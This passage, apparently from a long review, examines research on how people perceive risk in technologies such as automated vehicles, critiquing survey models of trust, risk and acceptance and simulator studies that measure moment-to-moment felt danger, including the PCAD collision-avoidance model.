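| Trust | 154 | −0.30 | −0.63 to 0.12 |
| Perceived benefit | 38 | −0.29 | −0.66 to 0.20 |
| Openness to new things | 78 | −0.16 | −0.48 to 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 27 | −0.13 | −0.41 to 0.18 |
| Other people's influence | 133 | −0.12 | −0.54 to 0.34 |

People who trust a technology or the organisations behind it tend to see less risk in it, but trust and perceived risk share only about 9 per cent of their variance on average. Knowledge and perceived risk share less than 2 per cent, and in some studies people who knew more saw more risk, so explaining how a product works is unlikely to reassure everybody. People who see more benefit in a technology also tend to see less risk in it. This fits the affect heuristic, the idea that people judge both risks and benefits by their feelings about something, but a correlation cannot show that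 feelings cause the pattern.

The averages also combine studies of very different technologies. Many of the studies are about mobile payments and online banking, which nobody expects to cause injury. The correlations did not detectably differ by type of technology, which is some reason to apply them to other technologies. But they measure how closely perceived risk is related to trust or knowledge, so they don't show that people see as much risk in a payment app as in a genetically modified crop.

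Food technology is closer to the case of the battery, because people eat the product. In *Are risk or benefit perceptions more important for public acceptance*, Bearth and Siegrist (2016) analysed 26 studies to find out whether perceived risk or perceived benefit has more influence on acceptance. The correlations between risk and acceptance, benefit and acceptance, and risk and benefit all varied a great deal, so a general answer may not exist. Based on a later experiment in Britain and Switzerland, Bearth, Kaptan and Kessler (2022) recommended in *Genome-edited versus genetically-modified tomatoes* that communication about gene technology discuss trade-offs with tangible benefits instead of concentrating on risk and safety.

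Trust and perceived benefits also substantially influence how risky people think nuclear energy is, the technology with the worst ratings in Slovic's early work. *Science literacy or value predisposition* reports this result from 34 studies with 32,938 participants. Knowledge influenced whether people accepted nuclear energy, but the average correlation between knowledge and perceived risk was −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

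Evidence on AI products is less direct. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from experiments in which people responded either to an AI system or to a human doing the same task. People responded slightly less favourably to the AI, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. The experiments' combined result does not show how much of this reluctance comes from fear of a loss, because Li and colleagues did not measure perceived risk. Acceptance was lower for tasks that involve sensitive personal data, as we would expect if people worry about their privacy.

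Li and colleagues also recorded whether the outcome of a task affects people other than the user, as it did in 33 of the 287 results. This made no significant difference to acceptance. People may still mind if a product hurts others, because Li and colleagues classified the tasks themselves and did not ask participants whether they feared for anybody. Every result also compares an AI with a human who could harm the same people, so a participant who worried equally about both would show no preference.

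## Perceived risk in surveys about automated vehicles

The safety of a self-driving car is as hard to judge as that of the home battery. A passenger learns almost nothing about how often the car crashes from a few uneventful rides, and a crash can kill people who never chose to ride in it. Over the past decade or so, researchers have asked tens of thousands of people how risky these cars seem and whether they would use one. Most respondents had never been in one, so they based their answers on news reports, films and their experience of ordinary driving.

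### The SAE levels

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts cars into six levels by how much of the driving they do. Most researchers choose a level and describe it to respondents before asking any questions.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
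| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over | Rides |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Rides |

The possible losses change with the level of automation. At Level 3, a driver may be reading when the car asks her to take over, so she could cause a crash by reacting too slowly. At Level 5, nobody expects her to react, but she also can't correct the car's mistakes. A survey about one level is therefore only weak evidence about perceived risk at another.

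### Which kinds of loss researchers kept

*An investigation of perceived risk dimensions in acceptability of shared autonomous vehicles* (Abbasi, Mamdoohi and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 earlier studies of automated vehicles by the kinds of risk they covered. Thirteen included performance risk and six included security risk, which here means the theft or misuse of personal data. One included physical risk and one included financial risk. None included social or time risk, and three treated risk as a single thing.

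Most researchers count crashes under performance risk, which can make physical risk look neglected. *The central role of trust and perceived risk* (Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues, 2025) defines performance risk as concern about safety if the system or equipment fails. This is reasonable, because a car that performs badly may hit something. It also matches what drivers report, since *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation.

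Featherman and Pavlou had added privacy risk to the theory to study online bill payment, and car researchers adopted it because automated cars record journeys and sometimes faces. Zhu, Janssen and Pu (2024), in *Are men from Mars, women from Venus?*, reduced the theory to safety and privacy risk when they surveyed 539 people about driverless taxis in Chongqing, China. They list safety risk, but not privacy risk, among the factors that reduced people's intention to use the taxis.

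For *Shaping the Future of Urban Mobility* (2024), Yu, Shen and colleagues surveyed 856 Shanghai residents about Level 4 cars. The table paraphrases statements from three of the surveys. Respondents rated how much they agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Label | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Something will probably go wrong when I use one | Performance risk | Kenesei and colleagues |
| A malfunction may cause accidents | Performance risk | Kenesei and colleagues |
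| Somebody will steal data about my journeys | Security risk | Abbasi and colleagues |
| A stranger sharing the car will hurt me | Physical risk | Abbasi and colleagues |
| The car will be slow and I will arrive late | Time risk | Abbasi and colleagues |
| My family does not want me to use one | Social risk | Abbasi and colleagues |
| Hackers will get into the car's computer | Perceived risk | Yu and colleagues |
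| The driver or owner will be legally liable | Perceived risk | Yu and colleagues |

The names given to types of risk can mislead. Abbasi and colleagues asked about cars that strangers share, and both of their statements about physical risk concern harm or harassment by other passengers. Their ranking of physical risk as fourth out of six therefore does not measure fear of crashing. Yu and colleagues measured perceived risk with statements about hacking, legal liability and privacy, which gave respondents no way to report a fear of being killed. Abbasi and colleagues also attribute security risk to Jacoby and Kaplan, whose list had psychological risk instead.

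The two-component model has almost disappeared from these questionnaires. The wording "I am concerned that" mixes likelihood with severity, and none of the statements measures severity separately. A respondent who thinks a fatal crash is extremely unlikely and one who expects frequent small faults could both tick "agree".

The surveys also contain little about harm to other people. A statement that malfunctions may cause accidents does not specify who gets hurt. Yu and colleagues did ask about effects on society, but only about good ones, such as fewer crashes and less pollution.

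### Risk that acts through trust

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2019) built an influential early model in *The roles of initial trust and perceived risk in public's acceptance*. They surveyed 216 people about Level 3 cars and added safety risk, privacy risk and initial trust (the trust people have in a product before using it) to the technology acceptance model. In their model, usefulness, ease of use and the two risks all affect initial trust. Trust then affects people's attitude to the cars, and attitude affects their intention to use them.

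Trust was the most important factor in a favourable attitude towards automated vehicles. People who saw more safety risk in the vehicles trusted them less, and this lower trust reduced their acceptance. Perceived privacy risk had no significant link with trust.

Trust is a mediator in this model, a step through which one thing affects another. The usual test for mediation compares two versions of a model. If safety risk predicts intention on its own but hardly does so once the model includes trust, researchers conclude that risk acts through trust. They call the mediation full when the direct link disappears and partial when some of it remains.

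Abbasi and colleagues applied this test to six kinds of risk. In 2021 they showed 723 people in Tehran a video about shared driverless cars and then surveyed them. Before the video, 53 per cent had never heard of such cars. The table gives the weight of each kind of risk on intention to use the cars, before and after they added trust as a factor.

| Kind of risk | Weight without trust | Weight with trust in the model | Conclusion |
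|---|---|---|---|
| Social | −0.520 | −0.385 | Partly through trust |
| Performance | −0.292 | −0.038 | Through trust |
| Time | −0.205 | −0.143 | Partly through trust |
| Physical | −0.111 | −0.052 | Through trust |
| Security | −0.086 | −0.038 | Through trust |
| Financial | −0.077 | −0.040 | Through trust |

This pattern makes sense because fear that a car will malfunction is a reason not to trust it. Someone who trusts the car completely may still avoid it because they fear arriving late or think a shared car is beneath them.

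The link between social risk and intention to use automated cars is probably weaker than it looks. One of the two statements used to measure social risk was that people dislike these cars and that the respondent agrees with them. Anyone who agrees with that statement has already said she dislikes the cars, so she is unlikely to intend to use one. Abbasi and colleagues suggest instead that owning a car brings prestige in developing countries, which may be true, but neither statement mentions prestige.

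The weights from risk to trust, including −0.889 for performance risk, are also hard to believe. If all six are standardised, they and the correlations that Abbasi and colleagues report between the kinds of risk imply that risk explains more than 100 per cent of the variation in trust. Performance risk may still be the main source of distrust, but the estimated size of its effect is unreliable.

### How much weight risk carries

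Two large surveys from 2026 leave out perceived risk. Saravanos's *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about Level 3 cars. Expected usefulness, other people's approval and expected enjoyment were the main predictors of intention, and the model explained intention well without any measure of risk or trust.

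Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, analysed the answers of 9,339 drivers in nine countries to the same survey project in 2021. They included trust and found that it mattered less than most earlier researchers had reported. Its weight on intention to use the cars was 0.245, compared with 0.360 for usefulness and 0.297 for other people's approval. Trust also made the cars seem more useful, which adds about 0.08 to its effect. In the same survey, 39 per cent of respondents disagreed that they planned to use a Level 3 car once one became available.

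Nordhoff and colleagues think their measure of trust may have been too narrow. They kept only two statements, about being suspicious of automated cars and feeling hesitant about using one, and reversed the scores. Hesitation could come from distrust, but also from the price or from enjoying driving.

Both surveys may have measured perceived risk under another name. Nordhoff and colleagues measured usefulness partly by whether respondents agreed that the car would help them reach their destination more safely. Someone who fears crashing in an automated car would presumably disagree, and the model would count that fear as a belief that the car is not very useful.

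Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of privacy risk perception on initial trust in autonomous vehicle*, measured both kinds of risk for Level 3 cars. They compared 165 people who work in the automated driving industry with 524 who do not. The professionals saw more risk and trusted the cars less. Their average safety risk rating was 3.98, compared with 2.69 for the others, and their average trust rating was 3.14, compared with 4.04.

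Across both groups, safety risk had a weight of −0.22 on trust, while privacy risk had no significant effect (−0.10). Other people's opinions had the largest weight, 0.51. Kenesei and colleagues found no significant effect of other people's opinions on either trust or intention, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the sample or the wording of the questions.

Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumers trust the cars too much. They may well be right, since people in the industry know more about how the systems fail. But the survey did not measure how safe the cars are, so it shows only that consumers and people in the industry disagree. That disagreement still casts doubt on the hope that better-informed consumers will worry less.

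Kenesei and colleagues surveyed 938 Hungarians, half of them aged 21 or younger, about Level 5 cars. In their model, usefulness and other favourable beliefs increase trust, trust reduces perceived risk, and lower risk increases intention. The weight from trust to risk was large (−0.779), but the weight from risk to intention was only −0.098, compared with a direct weight of 0.571 from usefulness to intention. They argue that trust and risk have a central role, but in their results the direct effect of usefulness on intention is far larger than its indirect effect through trust and risk.

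The table compares the weights on intention in the surveys that report them.

| Survey | People | Usefulness or benefit | Trust | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhoff and colleagues | 9,339 in nine countries | 0.36 | 0.25 | Not measured |
| Kenesei and colleagues | 938 in Hungary | 0.57 | No direct link in the model | −0.10 |
| Yu and colleagues | 856 in Shanghai | 1.68 | Not measured | −0.46 |
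| Abbasi and colleagues | 723 in Tehran | Not measured | 0.47 | −0.04 (performance) |
| Raue and colleagues | 1,484 in the United States | 0.53 | 0.22 | −0.07 |

Risk has a large weight only in the Shanghai survey, which did not measure trust. That survey's weight of 1.68 for usefulness is also a warning sign. Weights above 1 can occur when two predictors overlap so much that the method can't separate their effects, and here ease of use had a weight of 0.92 on usefulness. Such overlap can make weights far too large or give them the wrong sign. Yu and colleagues found that people who thought the cars easier to use saw more risk in them, the opposite of what Featherman and Pavlou found for bill payment. Yu's team suggests this is because a car without a steering wheel feels out of control. This is plausible, but the overlap could also have produced the result.

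Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, combined 36 studies in one model. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness, perceived risk and ease of use. Trust ranked first in every subgroup. Perceived risk remained significant only for American samples, for fully automated cars and for middle-aged people. Risk plausibly matters more when the car does all the driving, because the person inside can't step in. The regional and age differences are harder to explain, and the subgroups may differ in other ways.

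In a model that includes trust, usefulness and perceived risk, the weight for risk shows only how much it adds once the model has taken the other two into account. If people who fear a car also distrust it, the weight for trust will include most of the effect of fear. Perceived risk could therefore rank third and still be the main reason for distrust.

### Feelings about ordinary driving

Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019) reported the low weight for risk in the American survey. In *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars*, they proposed that people who know little about self-driving cars judge them by their feelings when driving regular cars. In 2016 they asked 1,484 American drivers how strongly they experienced feelings such as excitement, nervousness or alertness at the wheel, and then how risky and how beneficial it would be to use a self-driving car.

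Drivers who had stronger unpleasant feelings about driving saw more risk in self-driving cars, but also more benefit. The higher perceived benefit conflicts with the affect heuristic, which predicts that bad feelings make a technology seem both riskier and less useful. Raue and colleagues suggest that people who dislike driving think harder about what the new cars could do for them. A simpler explanation seems to be that nervous drivers find any car frightening and would also like someone else to drive.

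However, feelings, knowledge, driving experience, gender and education together explained only 3 per cent of the differences in perceived risk, compared with 22 per cent of those in perceived benefit and 26 per cent of those in trust. Feelings about driving may affect what people hope for from self-driving cars, but other factors must account for most of the differences in how risky the cars seem.

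Perceived risk correlated −0.44 with interest in using a self-driving car, but its weight was only −0.07 in a model that also included benefit and trust. Benefit correlated 0.80 with interest, so the respondents hardly distinguished "beneficial" from "something I would like to use".

Raue and colleagues also asked whether respondents would let a child ride alone in a self-driving car. One per cent would do so with a child under five, 3 per cent with a child between five and 12, and 19 per cent with a teenager between 13 and 17. Each extra point of perceived risk on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of letting a teenager ride alone by 0.72, while each point of benefit multiplied them by 1.58 and each point of trust by 1.48. A factor of 0.72 lowers the odds about as much as a factor of 1.39 raises them, so risk now mattered nearly as much as trust. Surveys that ask only about respondents'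 own interest may miss much of the worry about harm to others.

### Direct effect, trust or moderator

Researchers have proposed several ways in which risk could affect intention, and the surveys offer some support for each.

The simplest explanation is that perceived risk acts directly, so a person who fears a crash declines the ride. Bauer's theory suggests this, and Zhu and colleagues modelled risk this way. Kenesei and colleagues cite a study of driverless buses in which perceived risk affected people's intention to use them more strongly than usefulness, ease of use, other people's opinions or available support.

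Others think risk affects intention through trust. Abbasi and colleagues argue that people form initial trust from what they know of a car's benefits and risks, so risk has to come before trust. They cite Mitchell's view that trust matters only when people are exposed to some risk, and a meta-analysis in which the model fitted better without a direct path from risk to intention.

Trust could also come first and lower perceived risk. A person who trusts the manufacturer may conclude that the car is safe without knowing anything about its sensors. Kenesei and colleagues take this view, as does *A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services*, which is based on 580 respondents. In that study, people who trusted the driving system and the safety operators saw less safety risk and were more willing to use the service.

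Finally, risk may be a moderator, something that changes the strength of another link. If trust means willingness to rely on something that could hurt you, it should matter more when the possible harm is greater. Hardly anyone needs to trust a lift door very much, but she would need to trust a car at motorway speed. *No Risk No Trust* (2019) describes perceived risk as an inevitable but underestimated part of trust in automated driving. To test whether risk changes the effect of trust, researchers would add a product to the model:

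intention = a + b × trust + c × risk + d × (trust × risk)

If d is positive, trust makes more difference to people who see more risk. The models of Abbasi, Kenesei and Yu and their colleagues do not include this term, so they could not have detected a moderating effect. Their papers do report or cite evidence that generation and gender moderate the effect of risk. Abbasi and colleagues found that performance risk reduced trust more among baby boomers than among millennials, and Zhu and colleagues found that safety risk deterred women more than men.

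These proposals can all be partly true. Trust and perceived risk probably affect each other over time. For example, a person who trusts a car may ride in it without incident, then see less risk and trust it more.

### Why the surveys cannot settle it

Nearly all of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers surveyed each person once. In a structural equation model, the researcher chooses the direction of each assumed effect before fitting the model to the data.

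The figures of Kenesei and colleagues show how much depends on that decision. Trust correlates 0.831 with intention, risk correlates −0.644 with intention, and trust and risk correlate −0.725 with each other. Suppose we ignore all the other variables. With trust held constant, the weight of risk on intention is

(−0.644 + 0.831 × 0.725) / (1 − 0.725²) = −0.09

The same calculation for trust, with risk held constant, gives 0.77. We can now draw an arrow in either direction between risk and trust.

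| Assumed order | Total effect of risk on intention | Total effect of trust on intention |
|---|---|---|
| Risk affects trust | −0.09 − (0.725 × 0.77) = −0.64 | 0.77 |
| Trust affects risk | −0.09 | 0.77 + (0.725 × 0.09) = 0.83 |

Both versions reproduce the three correlations exactly, so no measure of fit can favour either. But they predict very different results if a company persuades people that its car is safer and so lowers perceived risk by one standard deviation. If risk affects trust, intention rises by 0.64 standard deviations. If trust affects risk, intention rises by only 0.09, because lowering perceived risk doesn't increase trust.

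The correlations would also be the same if trust and perceived risk had no effect on intention or on each other. Suppose people differ in how much they like new technology, and this liking correlates 0.97 with trust, 0.86 with intention and −0.75 with perceived risk. Multiplying these figures in pairs gives the correlations that Kenesei and colleagues found. A real questionnaire has more variables, which rules out some models but usually leaves many that fit about equally well.

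Overlap in the wording of trust and risk statements makes the problem worse. Kenesei and colleagues measured trust partly by whether respondents trust driverless cars to be a "robust and safe mode of transport", and risk partly by whether the cars' malfunctions might cause accidents. Somebody who agrees with the first statement can hardly be very worried about the second. Abbasi and colleagues used a trust statement that the cars are safe and reliable in bad weather, and a risk statement that their safe performance is not guaranteed. A strong link between the trust and risk answers may mainly show that people answer similar questions consistently.

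It is also unclear how firmly respondents hold these beliefs. Some respondents in Tehran had learned about shared driverless cars from a video only a few minutes earlier, and were probably forming an opinion as they filled in the questionnaire. Answers about intention also depend on what people imagine. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about driverless taxis already in service, over 80 per cent of respondents were willing to try one, but only 59 per cent planned to use them regularly.

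In these models, the order of the arrows is supposed to come from theory, and the statistics only test whether the data are compatible with that order. But one sensible theory puts trust first and another puts risk first, so theory doesn't settle the order here.

The data rule out some models. If trust affected intention only by reducing risk, trust and intention should correlate at 0.725 × 0.644, or 0.47, but they correlate at 0.83. So trust must also be linked to intention in some other way. Kenesei and colleagues left out a direct arrow from trust to intention, and their model probably fits only because usefulness, which correlates at 0.82 with trust, makes up for the missing arrow.

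Trust ranked first in every subgroup of the meta-analysis, which is unlikely to be luck. But averaging 36 cross-sectional surveys removes only random error. It leaves any error the surveys share, such as overlapping questions or the tendency of enthusiasts to answer every question favourably.

A company that only wants to forecast who will order a driverless taxi can use trust as a predictor without knowing why it works. But a correlation between trust and orders doesn't show that raising trust would raise orders. Most of these papers end with recommendations for building trust, which are justified only if trust affects whether people use the vehicles.

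Surveying the same people repeatedly, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend, would help show whether changes in perceived risk come before changes in trust. Surveying new people each time is less useful for this. Between 2019 and 2025, American drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars. General attitudes to automation therefore can't explain everything, but the trend doesn't show whether drivers lost trust because they saw more risk.

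Experiments give better evidence of whether perceived risk affects trust. In later studies, Sun and colleagues varied how much privacy risk people faced, and non-professionals trusted automated vehicles far less when the risk was high. So perceived risk can affect trust, at least for privacy, though trust may also affect perceived risk.

### Whether any survey tests minimisation

Yu and colleagues cite Bauer's 1960 paper for a "principle of minimal perceived risk", which Bauer never stated. They then test whether people who see more risk in automated cars are less willing to use them, and find that they are, with a weight of −0.46. We would expect this result if people minimise perceived risk, but also if they weigh risks against benefits or accept risk up to a limit.

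To test whether people minimise perceived risk, a researcher would have to ask them how risky each way of making a journey seems and which one they would take. Almost none of these surveys asks about the alternatives. Someone who rates a robotaxi 4 out of 5 for risk may still be minimising risk if she rates her own driving 5. *A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services* came closest, since it also measured the perceived safety risk of services with human drivers. But it modelled how much people intended to use the automated service, without checking whether each person preferred the option she thought safest.

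The weights for usefulness are some evidence against the rule that people minimise perceived risk. If people chose only by risk, usefulness should make no difference among people who see the same risk, yet it had a much larger weight than risk in Hungary and the United States. A defender of the rule could reply that people may call an automated car useful partly because they think it drives more safely than they do. That reply can't easily explain why comfort and spare time would matter too, but the surveys don't separate these benefits from safety.

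According to Abbasi and colleagues, respondents in a 2019 study by Liu and colleagues, *How safe is safe enough for self-driving vehicles?*, expected the cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. If this was a condition for accepting them, it does not look like minimising risk, because a minimiser would switch as soon as the new car was slightly safer than her old one. She might still want a margin if she doubted the official safety figure, since a car that is officially twice as safe may not seem any safer to her. We would need to know how risky she thought the car was after hearing the figure, as well as how safe she wanted it to be.

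## Perceived risk during an automated drive

Surveys record what people think of automated cars in general, usually before they have been in one. Researchers who study the drive itself instead use "perceived risk" to mean the danger a person feels from second to second while riding in the car or supervising it. This feeling can rise from nothing to alarm and fall again within ten seconds, for example when another car cuts in and brakes. Someone who gives automated cars a moderate risk score in a survey may feel no danger for most of a journey and a great deal at one junction.

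### Recording felt danger

The most direct way to measure perceived risk is to have people report it as they feel it. For the thesis *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024), 25 drivers supervised a Level 2 car in a simulator at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The car drove at 100 km/h on a motorway. Another car joined from a slip road and pulled in 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead, and the traffic in front then braked to 60 km/h, more sharply in some events than in others. Each driver went through 20 events, two of them without a merging car. The drivers pressed a sensor on the steering wheel harder the more unsafe they felt, and a bar of ten lights showed them how hard they were pressing. After each event they also rated its danger aloud from 0 to 10.

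Averaged over the drivers, the peak pressure for each event correlated at 0.98 with the spoken rating. The lights may have inflated this correlation, because a driver who had just seen seven come on could simply say "seven". When He, Happee and Wang (2023) reused the data in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, they noticed that the timing of the presses followed a fixed pattern whatever the danger at that moment, so they used only the peaks.

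Any rating may also change the experience it records, since a person who has to keep reporting danger will look for it. Many researchers would therefore prefer a bodily signal such as skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and which nobody can control at will. But motion sickness and mental effort raise it too. In the Delft experiment, the sensors gave usable readings for only two of the 25 drivers. *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation* found that skin conductance gave the clearest response of the signals tested on real roads, but it differed clearly from its normal level in fewer than half of the risky events. A classifier trained on the bodily signals could not identify individual events.

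Heart rate and pupil dilation were little better as measures of perceived risk. Heart rate in the Delft simulator rose after an event, but no more after a near miss than after a mild event. Across 397 events, pupil dilation had almost no correlation (0.03) with how hard the driver pressed. Brain measurements look more promising. Perello-March and colleagues (2023), in *How do drivers perceive risks during automated driving scenarios*, found that blood oxygen at the front of the brain rose with traffic complexity and with reported risk. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses electrodes on the scalp, and describes passengers going from calm to nervous as the car nears other traffic, then wanting to intervene. However, few people would wear an electrode cap on an everyday drive.

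Facial expressions would be easier to record, but they reveal very little about perceived risk. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, filmed people in a moving simulator while the car cornered and braked hard for a pedestrian. Of the 24 whose faces they could analyse, 15 showed no reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy, and fear was never the dominant expression. Those who looked happy may have been laughing from nerves, or they may have enjoyed the simulator, as many participants said they had.

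Braking is the measure closest to Cox's idea of inferring perceived risk from what people do. Seven of the 25 Delft drivers braked at least once, and those seven reported more risk and less trust. But the other 18 also rated some events as dangerous without ever braking, so counting brake presses would miss most of the danger drivers felt. The method also can't be used with robotaxi passengers, who have no brake pedal.

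### The same stop, with and without a pedestrian

Van Elburg and colleagues also tested what affects the feeling. Their 32 participants rated their comfort by turning a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable) while the simulator replayed a real drive to a stop sign. The car drove either calmly or dynamically, and in half of the runs a pedestrian crossed at the sign. The car's motion until it stopped was the same with or without the pedestrian.

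The pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style but made no difference in the calm style. If people added chance and danger, the pedestrian should have lowered comfort by about the same amount in both styles. The result looks more like multiplying, since a passenger who is sure the car will stop doesn't mind much what is in front of it. Bettman had looked for multiplying in his 1975 experiment and hardly found it.

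This evidence is only suggestive. The knob recorded comfort, so part of the drop came from the physical sensation of cornering. The experimenters had also falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. The person in danger was outside the car, so passengers' feelings seem to include fear of harm to someone else.

### A model based on how hard a crash is to avoid

Engineers want to use the movements of the cars to predict how much danger people feel, so that they can design automation that feels safe. A model by He and colleagues builds on a theory by the psychologist Ray Fuller, who argued that the feeling of risk follows the difficulty of the driving task and that drivers act to keep it within a range they prefer. Like Dowling and Staelin's dress buyers, Fuller's drivers accept some risk rather than trying to minimise it.

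The model is called potential collision avoidance difficulty, or PCAD. Its inputs are the positions, speeds, accelerations and sizes of the person's own car and one other vehicle. It treats the two as on a collision course if the other vehicle is getting closer while staying in the same direction in the driver's view, which is how pilots recognise the same danger. It then calculates

momentary perceived risk = smallest change in velocity that avoids the collision × (own speed / reference speed)^α

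The change in velocity can come from braking, steering or both. The second factor represents severity, since a crash at higher speed is worse, and α sets how much speed matters.

In an illustration from He and colleagues, a car doing 60 km/h (16.67 m/s) is 50 metres behind one doing 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and will reach it in six seconds. The driver of the faster car could avoid a crash by braking until the speeds match, a change of 8.33 m/s. Alternatively, if both cars are 1.8 metres wide, the driver could move 1.8 metres sideways in those six seconds, which takes a sideways speed of only 0.3 m/s. PCAD uses the smaller change, so the difficulty is 0.3. With a gap of 10 metres, the driver would have 1.2 seconds and the difficulty would be 1.5.

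Drivers also worry about what the other car might do. PCAD accounts for this by treating each vehicle as if it were moving towards the other somewhat faster than it is. If the allowance for the car in front is 3 m/s, the closing speed becomes 11.33 m/s and the difficulty at 50 metres rises from 0.3 to about 0.41. The severity factor, with a reference speed of 100 km/h and the fitted α of 0.52, is about 0.77, which gives a score of 0.31. Scores are in metres per second, so He and colleagues rescaled them to a 0 to 10 range before comparing them with ratings.

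PCAD explained 90 per cent of the variance in average ratings of the merging events with the allowance, and 58 per cent without it. The allowance also explains why a driver can feel uneasy behind a car going at the same speed, even though no collision is coming.

### How well the model fits

He and colleagues compared PCAD with three rivals. One is a regression they had fitted to the merging experiment, using the gap to the car in front and how hard that car brakes. In this regression, halving the smallest gap raises perceived risk by about 1.7 points out of 10. The other two, an energy model and the driving risk field, multiply the probability of a crash by its severity, as the two-component model does. PCAD leaves out probability because its designers accept the argument that people cannot keep track of how often rare events happen.

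The researchers used two sets of ratings, one from the merging events and one from an earlier experiment in which people drove manually at 90 km/h and obstacles suddenly appeared at various points ahead. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in points on the 0 to 10 scale. The "transferred" columns show the error when the researchers had tuned the model on the other set.

| Model | Merging | Merging, transferred | Obstacles | Obstacles, transferred |
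|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 2.25 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Gap and braking regression | 2.18 | 7.72 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Energy model | 2.76 | 4.86 | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| Driving risk field | 2.58 | 5.14 | 2.17 | 3.19 |

The regression narrowly outperforms PCAD on merging, and the driving risk field does so on obstacles, each on the data it was built from. PCAD's advantage is that it hardly gets worse when applied to a situation it was not tuned for, which is what a car maker would need.

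An error of more than two points out of ten is still large for predicting how one person feels. The model fits averages over drivers much better than individuals, partly because it uses the same formula for everyone. The obstacle data are also an easy test of the model because, as the researchers describe it, those drivers rated how much steering each obstacle required, which is nearly what PCAD calculates.

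The severity factor has hardly been tested. Speeds varied so little in the merging data that quite different values of α fitted almost as well, and for the obstacles He and colleagues set α to zero, which removes the effect of severity. In this model, only speed makes a crash worse. It would score stopping in front of a pedestrian the same as stopping in front of a cardboard box, whereas van Elburg's participants cared who was in the road. And since it considers one vehicle at a time, it ignores how a lorry in the next lane makes it harder to swerve.

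### Working out a curve from short clips

Ratings from a simulator are slow to collect. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, put videos of 105 simulated motorway events online. The events covered hard braking, merging and lane changes, and each video was cut into six-second clips. Each of 2,164 people watched 16 events and rated the most dangerous moment of every clip from 0 to 10, which produced 141,628 ratings.

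A clip rating records how risky the worst moment felt, but not when it came or how long it lasted. If a viewer rates three successive clips 2, 7 and 3, any number of curves could have those peaks. The researchers narrowed the choice by assuming that danger rises quickly and fades slowly after certain moments in the script, such as when the other car appears, changes lane or brakes. They took the shape of the rise and fall from continuous ratings by 25 people in a simulator, and used the clip ratings to set the height of each rise.

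The method was tested on continuous ratings of nine simulator events. The ratings were cut into pieces, only the peak of each piece was kept, and the method was used to recover the rest. The recovered curves were off by 0.29 points on average, with a mean rank correlation of 0.72. The evidence seems weaker than these figures suggest, because the simulator study had 25 people and 18 merging events, the same numbers as the Delft experiment whose timing He, Happee and Wang had judged unreliable.

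The curves show differences that a single score hides. Two clips had nearly the same peak, 5.4 and 5.1. In the first, the car followed another closely throughout, and perceived risk averaged 5.4. In the second, the car in front braked and the danger passed, and the average was 2.8. He and colleagues compare this with duration neglect, the tendency to judge an experience by its worst moments and ignore how long it lasted. But they had asked viewers to rate the worst moment, so viewers who ignored duration were following instructions.

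The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. On events it had not seen, its typical error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the driving risk field. While danger was rising, the network relied more on closing speed and the braking needed, and while danger was falling, it relied more on distance and speed. This is plausible, since a passenger who has just been frightened probably watches for the gap to widen again. However, the network was predicting the inferred curves, not risk that viewers had reported from moment to moment. The viewers also sat at a screen, where they felt no braking and could not intervene.

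### Information beforehand and errors on the way

What people hear about a car before the drive may affect how dangerous the drive feels. *No Risk No Trust* separates situational risk, which comes from the traffic and surroundings, from relational risk, which comes from relying on the particular system. In its second experiment, people heard that the automation was either more reliable or less reliable, then met situations of higher or lower risk. Trust was highest and perceived relational risk lowest when people had heard that the system was highly reliable and the situation was low-risk.

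Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, found that the effect of such information wears off quickly. They split 70 people into three groups. One group heard that self-driving cars crash more often than human drivers, another heard that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes, and the third heard nothing. The information had a large immediate effect on trust. Everyone then watched two recorded rides in real automated cars. In one, the car drove faultlessly, while in the other it got stuck at roadworks and the remote support team gave it wrong guidance.

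After the videos, the groups no longer differed significantly in perceived risk. The car's mistakes raised average perceived risk from about 3.8 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale and lowered trust from about 5.2 to 3.4. The group given the reassuring information still rated the risk slightly lower both times, and with about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

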